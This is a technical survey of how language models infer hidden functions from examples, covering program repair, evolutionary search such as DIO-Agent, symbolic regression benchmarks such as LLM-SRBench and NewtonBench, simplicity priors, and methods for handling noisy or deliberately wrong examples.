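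Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, used a similar loop. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules, a program checked them against the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one, for up to three rounds in total. On a set of list-processing tasks, GPT-4 solved 42.4% with one rule and no revision, 52.4% with five rules and no revision, 52.8% with one rule and revision, and 61.2% with five rules and revision.

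GPT-4 was much worse at applying its rules than at proposing them. On tasks that involved translating a small invented language, its rules solved more than 80% when a program applied them, but almost none when GPT-4 did. This is a good reason to write rules as code, which a computer can run.

Qiu and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 tended to repair a rule by adding an exception. For example, it first proposed removing the number 2 from a list, then changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained it and 2 otherwise. A patch like this can fit one more example without bringing the rule closer to the right one. If the first guess is completely wrong, the investigator probably needs to start again.

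Li and Ellis sampled many programs from their trained models and picked at random from those that fit the examples, without using repair. The models almost never wrote a correct program on the first try and needed tens or hundreds of attempts, which took a few minutes on one graphics card. On the text-editing problems, the sample contained a correct program 88% of the time, but the program picked was correct only 82% of the time, because some wrong programs also fit the examples. Li and Ellis suggest that a language model's tendency to make things up may be an advantage, since the examples filter out bad guesses.

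Because accuracy drops on unfamiliar problems, the choice of training problems matters. Naik, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics*, tested this on sound laws, the rules by which the sounds of an ancestral language changed into those of its descendants. A model trained on random rules and made-up but pronounceable words had an average pass rate of 59.1%. Training on real sound laws gave only 39.1% or 50.5%, depending on which language the words came from. The real laws may have been too uniform, so the model learned to expect too narrow a range of rules. The test covered only 85 laws, but it suggests that training problems don't have to resemble the hidden functions in every respect.

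### Keeping the parts that work

A program that fails may still contain useful steps. Khan, Gulwani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis*, give the example of shortening "17 Bruce Pl, East Kilbride, Glasgow G75 0PU" to "17 Bruce Pl, G75 0PU". The model's first program left the city in. Their system, SymLLM, can reuse this program in several ways:

- It can keep the first step, which splits the address at the commas, and ask the model for a program that turns the resulting pieces into the right output.
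- It can keep the last step, which joins two pieces with a comma. The model works out what the two pieces should have been, and then writes one program to extract the street and another to extract the postcode.
- It can keep the whole program and ask for a second one that corrects its output. This works only if the first program hasn't thrown away anything the answer needs.

The test of SymLLM used 665 text-editing tasks that GPT-4o had failed to solve in one initial attempt and four repairs. Keeping the whole program solved 115 tasks, keeping the first step solved 86, and keeping the last step solved 82. At least one of these three methods solved 210 tasks (31.6%). Some of this improvement may come from making more calls to the model, since a few fresh attempts would probably have solved some of the tasks too.

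SymLLM can also keep a program that is right on some examples, write another for the rest, and add a condition that chooses between them. This solved only 25 of the 221 tasks where the first program was partly right. The model tended to write conditions too specific to the examples, so the prompt had to emphasise general ones.

*Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) reuses fragments from several wrong programs at once. A language model writes a handful of programs, and a conventional search then builds new ones piece by piece in a small fixed language. The search favours pieces that the model used in the same position. If a fragment recurs in the model's programs, the search can insert it as a single unit. No piece scores zero, so bad suggestions should slow the search without ruling out the right program. But one version of the search keeps only the best partial programs,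 so it can still lose the right one.

Narcissus solved 40% of ARC tasks, compared with 13% for the model's own programs. The fragments may not account for the whole improvement, because the ARC runs also used an existing method for dividing a task into smaller ones. But Narcissus also consistently did better than asking the model to fix its own programs.

Any repair to a program can break something that used to work. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that learns how an unfamiliar environment works, checks for this by testing each revised program on everything the agent has observed so far.

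### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of programs. A language model edits one, a computer scores the result, and the better programs become the starting points for further edits. FunSearch used this method to find new mathematical constructions, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied it to a wider range of problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two systems that evolved solutions to ARC puzzles. Berman's evolved instructions in English, while Pang's evolved Python programs and built up a library of reusable parts.

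FunSearch and AlphaEvolve normally start with a working program and a known goal. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian et al., 2026) adapts their method to hidden functions. Its system, DIO-Agent, keeps several collections of programs, called islands, which occasionally exchange members. At each step, it shows the language model one program to edit, the two best programs on the same island, and another chosen at random. The model proposes a small change, which helps preserve code that already works.

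They illustrate the difficulty with these examples:

```
f(1) = []         f(6)  = [2, 3]
f(2) = [2]        f(8)  = [2, 2, 2]
f(3) = [3]        f(12) = [2, 2, 3]
f(4) = [2, 2]     f(30) = [2, 3, 5]
```

The function lists a number's prime factors. A lookup table with eight entries fits every example but fails on 9, and a search that scores programs only on fit would not favor any other program over it.

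A better route starts with very simple programs. One that always returns an empty list gets one example right, and one that returns `[n]` gets two. Adding a condition brings this to five:

```python
def divide_once(number):
    found = []
    if number % 2 == 0:
        found.append(2)
        number //= 2
    if number > 1:
        found.append(number)
    return found
```

For 8, this returns [2, 4], because it divides by 2 only once. Changing the first `if` to `while` makes it keep dividing, which gets seven examples right. The program still returns [2, 15] for 30, so it also has to try other divisors:

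```python
def divide_fully(number):
    found = []
    divisor = 2
    while number > 1:
        while number % divisor == 0:
            found.append(divisor)
            number //= divisor
        divisor += 1
    return found
```

Dong and colleagues treat the last two changes as a single step from a condition to a loop. Separating them shows that f(30) is the one example that the program dividing only by 2 does not fit. Without that example, a preference for simple programs would have favoured this program, even though it returns [9] for 9.

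### How DIO-Agent guides the search

DIO-Agent sorts the examples from simple to complex and reveals them in stages. Each stage starts from the best program of the previous one, and the system retests some earlier examples to check that they still pass.

The prompt also ranks seven kinds of edit, from putting a constant where there was nothing, through adding a condition, to turning a condition into a loop and an expression into a function. The programmer Robert Martin calls this order the Transformation Priority Premise. It comes from test-driven development, in which programmers write a test first and then just enough code to pass it. The prompt tells the model to infer a general rule and not to write lookup tables, but the model can ignore these instructions.

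When a program fails, the next prompt includes some of the inputs it got wrong, with the expected and actual outputs or the error message. It also includes feedback on the program's ancestors. Two programs with the same accuracy may need very different corrections, so a score alone wouldn't show what to fix.

Within each stage, DIO-Agent ranks programs by

```
score = accuracy - 0.1 * complexity - 0.1 * memorization
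```

Accuracy is the share of the current examples that the program gets right. The complexity penalty depends on things like length, and the memorization penalty measures how much of the examples appears in the code. If each penalty runs from 0 to 1, together they can subtract at most 0.2. A lookup table that fits all eight examples would then score at least 0.8, while a general program that gets six right would score at most 0.75. The penalties therefore matter mainly when two programs fit about equally well.

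### Results on 125 hidden functions

Dong and colleagues built a benchmark of 125 tasks, each with eight visible examples and 15 hidden tests. A program has to pass all 15 tests to count as correct, except on the ten image tasks, where the score is the share of tests passed. The table shows results in percent with DeepSeek V3.2 as the language model. CodeEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, had the highest average of the rival methods.

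| Level | Tasks | Single attempt | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve | DIO-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62 | 35.48 | 51.61 | 61.29 | 61.29 |
| Algorithm | 35 | 48.57 | 60.00 | 60.00 | 71.43 |
| Geometry | 18 | 33.33 | 55.56 | 44.44 | 61.11 |
| Images | 10 | 11.33 | 22.00 | 32.67 | 40.67 |
| Average | | 32.18 | 47.29 | 49.60 | 58.63 |

The average gives each level equal weight, so ten image tasks count as much as 62 basic ones. On the other 115 tasks, the percentages correspond to 45 solved by a single attempt, 67 by CodeEvolve and 74 by DIO-Agent. Evolutionary search in general therefore accounts for most of the improvement over a single attempt, and DIO-Agent's own additions for a smaller part.

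Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar pattern, with one exception:

| Level | Single attempt | AlphaEvolve | DIO-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.10 | 54.84 | 61.29 |
| Algorithm | 57.14 | 68.57 | 65.71 |
| Geometry | 38.89 | 44.44 | 72.22 |
| Images | 12.67 | 20.67 | 30.00 |

AlphaEvolve did slightly better on the Algorithm tasks, 24 to 23. DIO-Agent's clearest advantage was in geometry, where it solved 13 tasks and AlphaEvolve solved eight.

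Dong and colleagues tested the features by removing them one at a time, again with DeepSeek. The average fell from 58.63% to 51.33% without the staged examples, to 53.80% without the ordered edits, and to 54.61% without the feedback on failures.

DIO-Agent averaged 63.66%, compared with 40.28% for making 40 independent attempts and keeping the best. These averages appear to leave out the image tasks. A single attempt scored 14.56% in this comparison, less than half its score in the main results, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the comparison.

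In another test, DIO-Agent chose its own inputs, as a black-box investigator would. It started with two examples and added two more each time its program fitted them all. It averaged 60.84%, compared with 46.61% for AlphaEvolve. The test covered only a quarter of the tasks, so it doesn't show whether DIO-Agent did better with its own inputs than with the eight it normally receives.

### Are simpler programs more often right?

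DIO-Agent's runs seem to support a preference for simplicity. Dong and colleagues tracked how the best program changed from stage to stage on the 115 tasks without images. It passed the hidden tests in 17 of the 18 runs where it kept getting simpler (94.4%), but in only 9 of the 34 where it kept growing (26.5%). Programs grew more often on hard tasks, but in a larger set of runs the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty.

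This doesn't show that simplifying a program makes it more likely to be right. A search that hasn't found the rule will keep adding special cases, so the program may grow because the search is failing. Removing the ordered edits is a better test, and it reduced the number of tasks solved from 74 to 71. The effect is small, although the penalty on complex programs may still have been in place.

Length is still a useful warning sign that a program is wrong even though it fits the examples. In 36 of the 42 runs that failed the hidden tests, the program fitted every visible example. These 36 programs averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for the successful ones. The warning doesn't work for geometry, where the seven programs that fitted the examples and then failed averaged only 247 characters.

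There is also a theoretical argument for simplicity. Suppose a function returns True or False and the investigator has eight examples. A lookup table can match any of the 256 possible patterns of outputs, so finding a table that fits is no evidence for it. Suppose the investigator also had ten short rules in mind, each predicting a different pattern, and one of them fits. If it initially considered a short rule and an arbitrary table equally likely, and gave every option within each group the same probability, the rule that fits is now about 26 times as likely as the table that fits (1/10 against 1/256). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the general point that a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible results, so the result that occurs supports the model less.

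The calculation above assumes that short rules as a group start out as likely as all the tables together, so it gives no reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious basis for that belief. The calculation also gives no way to choose between two short rules that both fit.

Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Listing prime factors takes two loops in plain Python but one call with a suitable mathematics library. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) therefore treats the choice of language as part of the assumption. This is less of a problem when people wrote the hidden functions, because programming languages tend to make common tasks short. It is a bigger problem for neurons, which may compute something that is simple for a network but requires a very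 long Python program.

Sun and Saparov (2025) found in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* that language models struggled to give explanations that were both correct and as simple as possible. The models could explain observations in simple settings but had trouble in complex ones. A short program also isn't always easier for a model to find. In Li and Ellis's experiments, the length of the correct program was a poor guide to how many attempts the model needed.

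A preference for simplicity can also count against the right program when the target function has a special case. A program that omits the special case fits just as well until a query reveals it, so even Chan and Cotterell's ideal method would return a wrong program if the simpler one had the higher prior. Even after a query reveals the special case, a score like DIO-Agent's may not favour the right program. With eight examples, a branch that fits one more of them raises accuracy by 0.125, which is more than the complexity penalty can subtract if complexity is measured from 0 to 1. With 100 examples, the same branch would add only 0.01, and a modest increase in length could cancel that out.

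## Numeric functions: finding the formula and fitting its constants

DIO-Agent ranks programs mostly by the share of examples they fit, which can mislead a search for a numeric formula. The search has to find both the form of the formula, such as a constant plus a sine wave, and the values of its constants. Language models often guess both at once, and a program with the right form can then score badly because a single constant is slightly off.

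### A sine wave with one constant slightly wrong

Suppose the target function and the candidate program are

```
f(x) = 5 + 3 sin(2x)
g(x) = 5 + 3 sin(2.02x)
```

The program has the right form and two of the three constants, but its frequency is off by 1%. Its wave almost coincides with the true one near x = 0, and the two drift apart by 0.02 radians for every unit of x. At x = 128, the end of FIND's range, the gap is 2.56 radians, and a gap of 3.14 would make the waves exact opposites.

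If both waves go through many cycles between -L and L, the average squared error is close to

```
b^2 * (1 - sin(dL) / (dL))
```

where b is the height of the wave and d is the error in the constant that multiplies x. With b = 3, d = 0.02 and L = 128, this gives 9 × (1 - 0.549/2.56) = 7.07. The exact figure is 7.05. The table compares the program with one that always returns 5.

| Measure | 5 + 3 sin(2.02x) | Always 5 |
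|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, -128 to 128 | 7.05 | 4.50 |
| NMSE as in FIND, -128 to 128 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Average squared error, -10 to 10 | 0.06 | 4.42 |

Over the wide range, a search that compares the two would keep the flat line and discard the program with the right form whenever its constant is off by more than about 0.015.

A numerical optimizer can adjust the constant, but it needs a good starting point because it usually moves each constant in whichever direction lowers the error. Here the error is nearly the same for every value more than a few hundredths away from 2, so an optimizer that starts at 1 has almost no information about which way to move. It will probably shrink the wave until it becomes the flat line. Fitting the range from -10 to 10 first makes this easier, because a constant within about 0.19 of the right value then gives a lower error than the flat line.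 Another solution is to try hundreds of values for this constant and calculate the best values of the other two for each.

No optimizer can make up for badly chosen queries. At every whole number, sin(2x) equals sin((2 + 2π)x), so an investigator that tries only whole numbers can't tell a slow wave from a fast one. A single query at 0.5 would distinguish them.

### How LLM-SR divides the work

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, had the language model choose only the form. It writes a Python function with placeholders for the constants:

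```python
def equation(x, params):
    return params[0] + params[1] * np.sin(params[2] * x)
```

The system then repeats four steps:

1. It shows the model a short description of the scientific problem and two earlier programs, and asks for four new ones.
2. A numerical optimizer fits each program's constants to the data.
3. The system scores each program by its average squared error after fitting.
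4. It keeps a program that beats the best one in its group. Later prompts draw on these programs, favouring those that are accurate and short.

LLM-SR works from a fixed dataset and makes no queries. The error determines which programs the model sees, and so guides its next proposal.

Shojaee and colleagues tested what happened when GPT-3.5 had to write the constants as well as the formula. On a made-up oscillator problem, the normalized mean squared error (NMSE) rose from 0.0000002 to 0.378. Removing only the repeated revision raised it to 0.101. These increases are large, but they come from only one problem and an old model.

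They also compared LLM-SR with PySR, a widely used program that evolves formulas without a language model. On a bacterial growth problem, LLM-SR with the open model Mixtral had an NMSE of 0.0037 outside the range of the data, compared with 1.01 for PySR. LLM-SR ran for about 2,500 rounds and PySR for over two million. But on the oscillator just mentioned, LLM-SR with Mixtral did worse than PySR (0.0030 against 0.0002), so the results depend on which model proposes the forms.

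The optimizer can also fail to find the right constants. In the version of LLM-SR that Shojaee and colleagues ran on LLM-SRBench, the optimizer starts with every constant at 1. For the sine wave above, this could give a formula with the right form a bad score.

### Recovering equations or recalling them

On well-known physics equations, LLM-SR reached a low error within 20 rounds. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was reproducing memorized equations. LLM-SRBench has two groups of equations meant to prevent this.

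LSR-Transform contains 111 known equations rearranged to give a different variable. For example, the usual equation for the energy of an oscillator becomes an equation for its mass. LSR-Synth contains 128 equations that combine familiar terms with invented ones. An equation for the speed of a chemical reaction might include the standard term -kA, where A is a concentration, and the unusual term kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

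The best method in 2025, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, found the right form for 31.5% of the equations in LSR-Transform. Shojaee and colleagues give 28.1% as the best result on LSR-Synth, but this figure covers only materials science, one of its four fields. Across all four fields, the best method found the right form for only about 14% of the equations.

Models at the time could recall few of the equations. When asked for them without seeing any data, GPT-4o-mini got 7% of LSR-Transform right, and the other two models did worse. On LSR-Synth, all three scored zero, except for GPT-4o-mini's 4.5% in physics.

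Newer models can recall or derive many more of the rearranged formulas. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, repeated the test on LSR-Transform and found that GPT-4.1 got 35% right without any data, more than the best method of a few months earlier got with data. In one printed answer, o4-mini starts from the energy of an oscillator and solves for the mass, so it finds the formula by algebra rather than from data.

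*Deliberate Evolution* (2026) and *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* both use LLM-SRBench because its design should prevent memorization. That is no longer a good reason to use LSR-Transform. LSR-Synth is probably still safer, since knowing the physics doesn't reveal which invented terms someone added.

### Later systems

*L2G-SR*, published in October 2026, appears to have the strongest results on LSR-Synth. It learns how to guide the language model's search. The table shows the percentage of equations that four systems predicted accurately with Llama 3.1-8B. An equation counts as accurately predicted if the program's error is within 1% on at least 95% of test points.

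| Equations | LLM-SR | A-SR | SR-Scientist | L2G-SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | 34.2 | 40.5 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| Physics | 6.8 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 89.4 |
| Materials science | 60.0 | 84.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| Chemistry | 16.7 | 31.9 | 63.9 | 85.1 |
| Biology | 12.5 | 50.0 | 20.8 | 68.1 |

The language model is small and dates from 2024, so the gains over LLM-SR come from the search around it. Some figures for the competing methods come from other papers, where those methods may have been run differently. L2G-SR also isn't best on every measure. Its NMSE in biology was about 0.006, roughly a thousand times A-SR's, so it presumably failed badly on a few equations.

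On LSR-Transform, *InsightSR* (2026) reports a score of 80.2%, compared with 50.5% for LaSR, the previous best. InsightSR uses a language model to narrow the space of formulas to search, and needs only 3 to 30 model calls. The tolerance is looser, at 10%. InsightSR also used Qwen 3.5 27B, while LaSR's score came from a run with GPT-4o-mini. A 2026 model can probably work out many of these equations without data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the search contributed.

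These figures all measure prediction, and progress on form is harder to see. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* used GPT-5 to judge form on LLM-SRBench and found that the methods it compared got the form right less than 10% of the time. The methods and the judge differ from those used in 2025, so this doesn't mean that performance has fallen.

### Altered laws of physics

NewtonBench changes physical laws so that models can't succeed by recalling them. In one version, gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. In a harder version, it also depends on the square of the sum of the masses instead of their product. Three models that had to guess the laws without data all scored zero, even after a hint that the laws were different.

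Unlike LLM-SR, the agents choose their own queries, up to 20 in each of 10 rounds. The benchmark has 108 altered laws from 12 areas of physics, each in three settings. In the easiest, the agent sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system whose other equations the agent knows. For example, the agent might set the properties of a gas and the distance to a wall, learn how long an echo takes to return, and then have to work back to the speed of sound.

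Zheng and colleagues prove that a finite number of queries is enough to identify each law when there is no noise. The proof assumes that the law belongs to a finite list of forms and that some finite set of inputs is enough to distinguish them all. Because of these assumptions, the result is consistent with the general point that endlessly many programs fit any set of examples.

A judge model checks whether the agent's formula has the right form. It ignores constants that only scale the output, but counts an exponent of 2.02 instead of 2 as wrong. The boundary between form and constants is partly a choice, because an optimizer can fit an exponent like any other number, but physicists would regard a different exponent as a different law.

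The table gives the percentage of laws that three models identified, with and without a tool for running Python, and the average number of queries they made.

| Model | Identified, no code | Identified, with code | Queries, no code | Queries, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 29 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 63.7 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 18.9 | 81 | 31 |

GPT-5 used only 29 of its 200 possible queries. Its success rate fell to 40% on the hardest laws in the most complex systems, compared with 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

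### Why a code tool helped some models and not others

The code tool helped GPT-4.1 because the model was bad at arithmetic. In one run without code, GPT-4.1 doubled the distance between two masses from 4 to 8, and the force fell by a factor of 2.83. That drop matches an exponent of 1.5, since 2^1.5 is about 2.83, but GPT-4.1 still submitted an inverse-square law, which would have given a factor of 4. With code, it tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and found that 1.5 fit best.

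The strongest models did slightly worse with the tool. GPT-5's score fell by 2.6 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on the hardest tasks, from 17% to 22%. There is stronger evidence that the tool hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, which got worse when Zheng and colleagues let them use it once instead of not at all.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that code leads stronger models to settle too early on a formula that fits reasonably well. GPT-5-mini used code more for fitting functions than GPT-4.1 did, and less for basic arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash also used fewer words associated with exploring alternatives, such as "what if", when it had the code tool. They caution that this evidence is only correlational.

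For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried twice to find a hidden law that made heat proportional to a material's heat capacity to the power 2.5, once without code and once with it. Without code, it found that doubling the heat capacity multiplied the result by about 5.7, and took the logarithm to get the exponent of 2.5. With code, it tested a few formulas with whole-number exponents, found that none fit, and submitted the ordinary textbook law, which its own data had already ruled out.

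In LLM-SR, by contrast, the optimizer made an enormous difference. The results probably differ because LLM-SR keeps asking for new forms for thousands of rounds, whatever the current score. In NewtonBench the agent decides when to stop, and a tool that quickly produces a decent fit makes it easier to stop too soon.

Noise also affected the model's ability to find the right form of a law more than its ability to predict outputs. Zheng and colleagues added random error to the outputs that GPT-5-mini saw. Even the lowest noise level, 0.0001, reduced the share of laws it identified by 12% to 16%. As the noise increased to 0.1, this share kept falling, but the model's prediction error stayed about the same. The code tool didn't help. The strict rule about exponents may explain part of the drop, since an agent that fits an exponent to noisy data and doesn't round it will fail.

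### When the target is a network imitating a formula

An agent can also get the form of a function wrong because it tests too narrow a range. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) examined 31 runs in which agents built on leading models tried to discover physical laws. One agent experimented only under mild conditions, where the right force law and a wrong one produce nearly the same motion. Its program predicted every test trajectory to within the noise but used the wrong law. *EurekaBench* (2026) found a similar gap across several sciences. The strongest agents came close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but scored much lower on scientific insight.

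Testing a program outside the range it was fitted to can expose a wrong formula. LLM-SRBench reserves the last tenth of the data in LSR-Synth for this purpose, and every method had larger errors there. But the test works only if the black box still follows the true formula outside that range, and a neural network trained to imitate a formula may not.

Schwettmann and colleagues, for example, built FIND's small networks from units that return zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Adding such units together gives a chain of straight segments, and the output continues in a straight line after the last bend. The training inputs ran from -100 to 100, so training did not fit the network to the formula outside that range.

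How much this matters depends on the formula. An ideal network would match its formula perfectly from -100 to 100 and then continue in a straight line at the slope it had at each end. The table shows how the formula would score as a description of such a network under FIND's rule, which covers -128 to 128. The calculation is not from the FIND paper.

| Formula | Formula's value at 128 | Network's output at 128 | NMSE |
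|---|---|---|---|
| x squared | 16,384 | 15,600 | 0.0005 |
| sin(x) | 0.72 | 23.6 | 0.99 |

The formula x squared passes easily, but sin(x) scores about as badly as a program that always returns zero, even though sin(x) is exactly right on 78% of the range. A real network this small might not learn 32 cycles of a sine wave properly, and then sin(x) would be wrong inside the training range too.

The right description is of the network's actual output, because that is the function the investigator can run. The formula describes what the people who trained the network wanted it to compute. Someone who relies on the network needs to know where the two differ. Still, a program that copied every bend would be no easier to understand than the network's weights. A better description gives the formula and says where it stops:

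```python
def imitation(x):
    if x > 100:
        return math.sin(100) + math.cos(100) * (x - 100)
    if x < -100:
        return math.sin(-100) + math.cos(-100) * (x + 100)
    return math.sin(x)
```

An investigator could find the straight part with a few queries. If the outputs at 110, 120 and 130 rise by equal steps, the sine wave has ended. That would also strongly suggest that the target function is a network. Getting equally strong evidence from inputs between -100 and 100 would take more queries.

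## Noise and wrong examples

Testing whether three outputs rise by equal steps works only if the outputs are exact, but real outputs often contain errors. *Random output noise* changes every output by a small random amount, as in 15% of FIND's numeric functions. A *random wrong example* is an isolated mistake, such as a typo, among otherwise correct outputs. A *deliberately chosen wrong example* is a mistake someone picks to lead the investigator to the wrong program.

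For example, `reverse_then_replace` turns 'banana' into 'bnbnbb'. A typo might change this to 'bnbnhb', which no plausible program would return. Someone who wanted to mislead the investigator would write 'ananac' instead, because `reverse_then_shift` returns it.

Several leading studies assume that outputs are always right. Chan and Cotterell require deterministic programs and exact answers, and leave noisy users to future work. CodeARC supplies only correct examples, and Geng and colleagues also used noise-free black boxes.

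### Why rejecting programs fails

Programming by example usually rejects any program that misses an example, so a single wrong output eliminates the true program. After the typo, the investigator has to find a program that turns 'apple' into 'elppb' and 'banana' into 'bnbnhb'. It could add a special case for 'banana', but any program that fits both examples is wrong.

Random output noise causes the same problem on nearly every example. Suppose the target function is 2x + 1 plus noise, and it returns 1.1, 2.8, 5.2 and 6.9 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula 2x + 1 misses all four outputs. This one fits them all:

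```
1.1 + 1.7x + 0.35x(x - 1) - 0.2333x(x - 1)(x - 2)
```

It has fitted the noise as well as the line, and at x = 10 it gives about -118 instead of 21.

One remedy is to accept any program whose output is close enough to the examples. This works if the errors have a known limit, but it lets more wrong programs through. Barnaby and colleagues had this problem with their handwritten ledger. Once each unclear digit could take several values, all four candidate programs fitted the user's answer. Asking the user to identify one digit eliminated only one of the four.

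### Trading misses against complexity

Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, replace the usual rule with a score:

```
total = loss + penalty * complexity
```

The loss measures how badly a program fits the examples, and the search returns the program with the lowest total loss. The usual rule that a program must fit every example is the special case where the loss is zero for a perfect fit and infinite otherwise.

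The table shows the score applied to the four noisy outputs above. The loss is the total squared error, the complexity is the number of constants, and the penalty is 1 per constant.

| Program | Constants | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 1 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| 1.98x + 1.03 | 2 | 0.098 | 2.098 |
| The formula that fits everything | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The line scores best, and would with any penalty between about 0.05 and 19.6. The noise still shifts its constants slightly, but at x = 10 the line gives 20.83, close to the true 21.

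Handa and Rinard tested the method on text editing, using an exhaustive search of a small programming language and no language model. In one experiment, they deleted a character from every output in 16 tasks, each with four to seven examples. A task might then show 'Marie Curie' becoming 'arie' and 'Niels Bohr' becoming 'Nels'. A program that returns the first name would give 'Marie' and 'Niels', which don't match the outputs shown but differ from them by only one deleted character each.

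With a loss designed for single deletions, the search found a correct program for all 16 tasks, even though every example output was wrong. With a general measure of edit distance, it did so for eight tasks and needed two or three undamaged examples for the others. With a loss that only counted misses, it always needed at least one undamaged example, and on one task it needed all four.

In another experiment, digits were replaced at random in sets of 400 phone-number examples. At the highest setting, about 54% of the digits were wrong, and the search still found a correct program every time. A correct program would still match about 46% of the digits, while an unrelated one would match about 10%, so the two are easy to tell apart with 400 examples.

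These results use a fairly weak standard, since a program counted as correct if it reproduced the original outputs for the same inputs.

### What the loss assumes about the noise

The deletion experiment worked best when the loss matched the noise. Again working with Rinard, Handa (2021), in *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, worked out which loss is best when the noise is known. By Bayes' rule, a program's probability after the examples is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability that the noise would turn its outputs into the observed ones. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the most probable program is the one with the lowest value of

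```
-log(prior) - log(probability of the observed outputs, given the program's outputs)
```

The first term acts as the complexity penalty, and the second is the best loss. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the loss is the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant, so doubling s makes each squared error count a quarter as much. With no noise, the best loss gives the usual rule, so that rule is right only for an investigator that is certain every output is correct.

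An investigator that doesn't know what kind of noise to expect can average the probability over several kinds. If it assumes the wrong kind, it can reject the true program. For example, a loss designed for replaced characters is infinite whenever two strings differ in length, so one deleted character is enough to rule that program out, no matter how many other examples there are.

Sometimes no choice of loss function can help. Handa gives the example of two programs, one that puts an "a" in front of a word and one that puts a "b" there, with noise that always deletes the first character. The outputs are then identical, and more examples won't change this, though different inputs might. In a variation, the programs add one letter or two depending on a switch in the input. When they add two, one survives the deletion and reveals which program is running.

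Handa also proves that the search finds the true program with near certainty as examples accumulate, if the inputs can distinguish the programs and the noise leaves enough information. The proof covers a finite set of programs and assumes that the inputs don't depend on the hidden program, so it doesn't directly cover an investigator that uses earlier outputs to choose its next query.

### Noise terms and repeated queries

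The same idea can be added to Chan and Cotterell's method, which reduces a program's weight to zero after one miss. Suppose the candidates are again x squared (50%), 2x (30%) and x + 2 (20%). The investigator assumes that each output has a 90% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being any particular wrong value. The investigator therefore multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 for a match and 0.01 for a miss, then rescales the weights. The target function is x squared, but the first output is wrong.

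| After learning that | x squared | 2x | x + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(3) = 6 (wrong) | 1.8% | 97.5% | 0.7% |
| f(4) = 16 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
| f(5) = 25 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

The true program recovers after two correct outputs. Chan and Cotterell's stopping rule would also have to change, because it would return 2x after the first query.

For numeric functions, the investigator can put the noise into the program itself:

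```python
def noisy_line(x):
    return 1.98 * x + 1.03 + random.gauss(0, 0.2)
```

The last term adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The program predicts both the centre and the spread of the outputs, so anyone can test both predictions. About 95% of new outputs should fall within 0.4 of the line.

If the search can set the noise level freely, however, the formula that fits every example again scores best. Because that formula makes no errors, the search can set its noise close to zero, which makes the observed outputs extremely probable under it.

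Running the target function several times at x = 0 prevents this, because it measures the noise without assuming any formula. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula that fits all four outputs explains them only about 3.4 times as well as the line does, so a modest preference for simple programs is enough to favor the line.

Averaging repeated outputs for the same input also reduces the noise. If a single output has a standard deviation of s, the average of n outputs has a standard deviation of s divided by the square root of n, so 16 repeats reduce a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.05. For text, the investigator can take the most common output. If each output has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, most of the outputs will be wrong in about 6% of sets of five and 2% of sets of nine.

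Repeating inputs helps only if the errors differ from run to run. A typo in a stored table comes back every time, and so does a true exception to the rule. Repeats also use up queries. With 20 queries, running each input five times leaves only four different inputs. There is little direct evidence on whether repeats are worthwhile. The phone-number sets included repeated examples with fresh errors, but Handa and Rinard didn't measure how much the repeats contributed.

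### The margin between two programs

A deliberately chosen error can do much more damage than a random one. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, explain why with two examples:

```
Ada Lovelace -> Ada
Grace Hopper -> Grace
```

Suppose the true program returns the first word of a name, a rival program returns the second, and there are two examples to fit. If someone changes the output for 'Grace Hopper' from 'Grace' to 'Hopper', each program fits one example and misses the other. If the synthesizer then chooses the rival, its program will return 'Turing' for 'Alan Turing'. The synthesizer may also flag 'Ada', the correct output in the other example, as the error.

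The *margin* is the number of examples on which the true program and the rival give different outputs. Here it is two. Adding 'Duran Duran' would leave it at two, because both programs return 'Duran'.

Suppose the margin is m, so the rival program misses m examples and the true program misses none. If someone changes k of those m outputs to match the rival, the true program misses k examples and the rival misses m - k. The two tie when k is half of m, and the rival is ahead when k is larger. Putting the rival ahead takes one change when the margin is one and three when it is five.

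This assumes that the two programs are equally complex. Si and Zhang's synthesizer ranks programs by fewest misses, then by simplicity, then by a fixed order. It therefore chooses a more complex program over a simpler one only if the more complex program has fewer misses.

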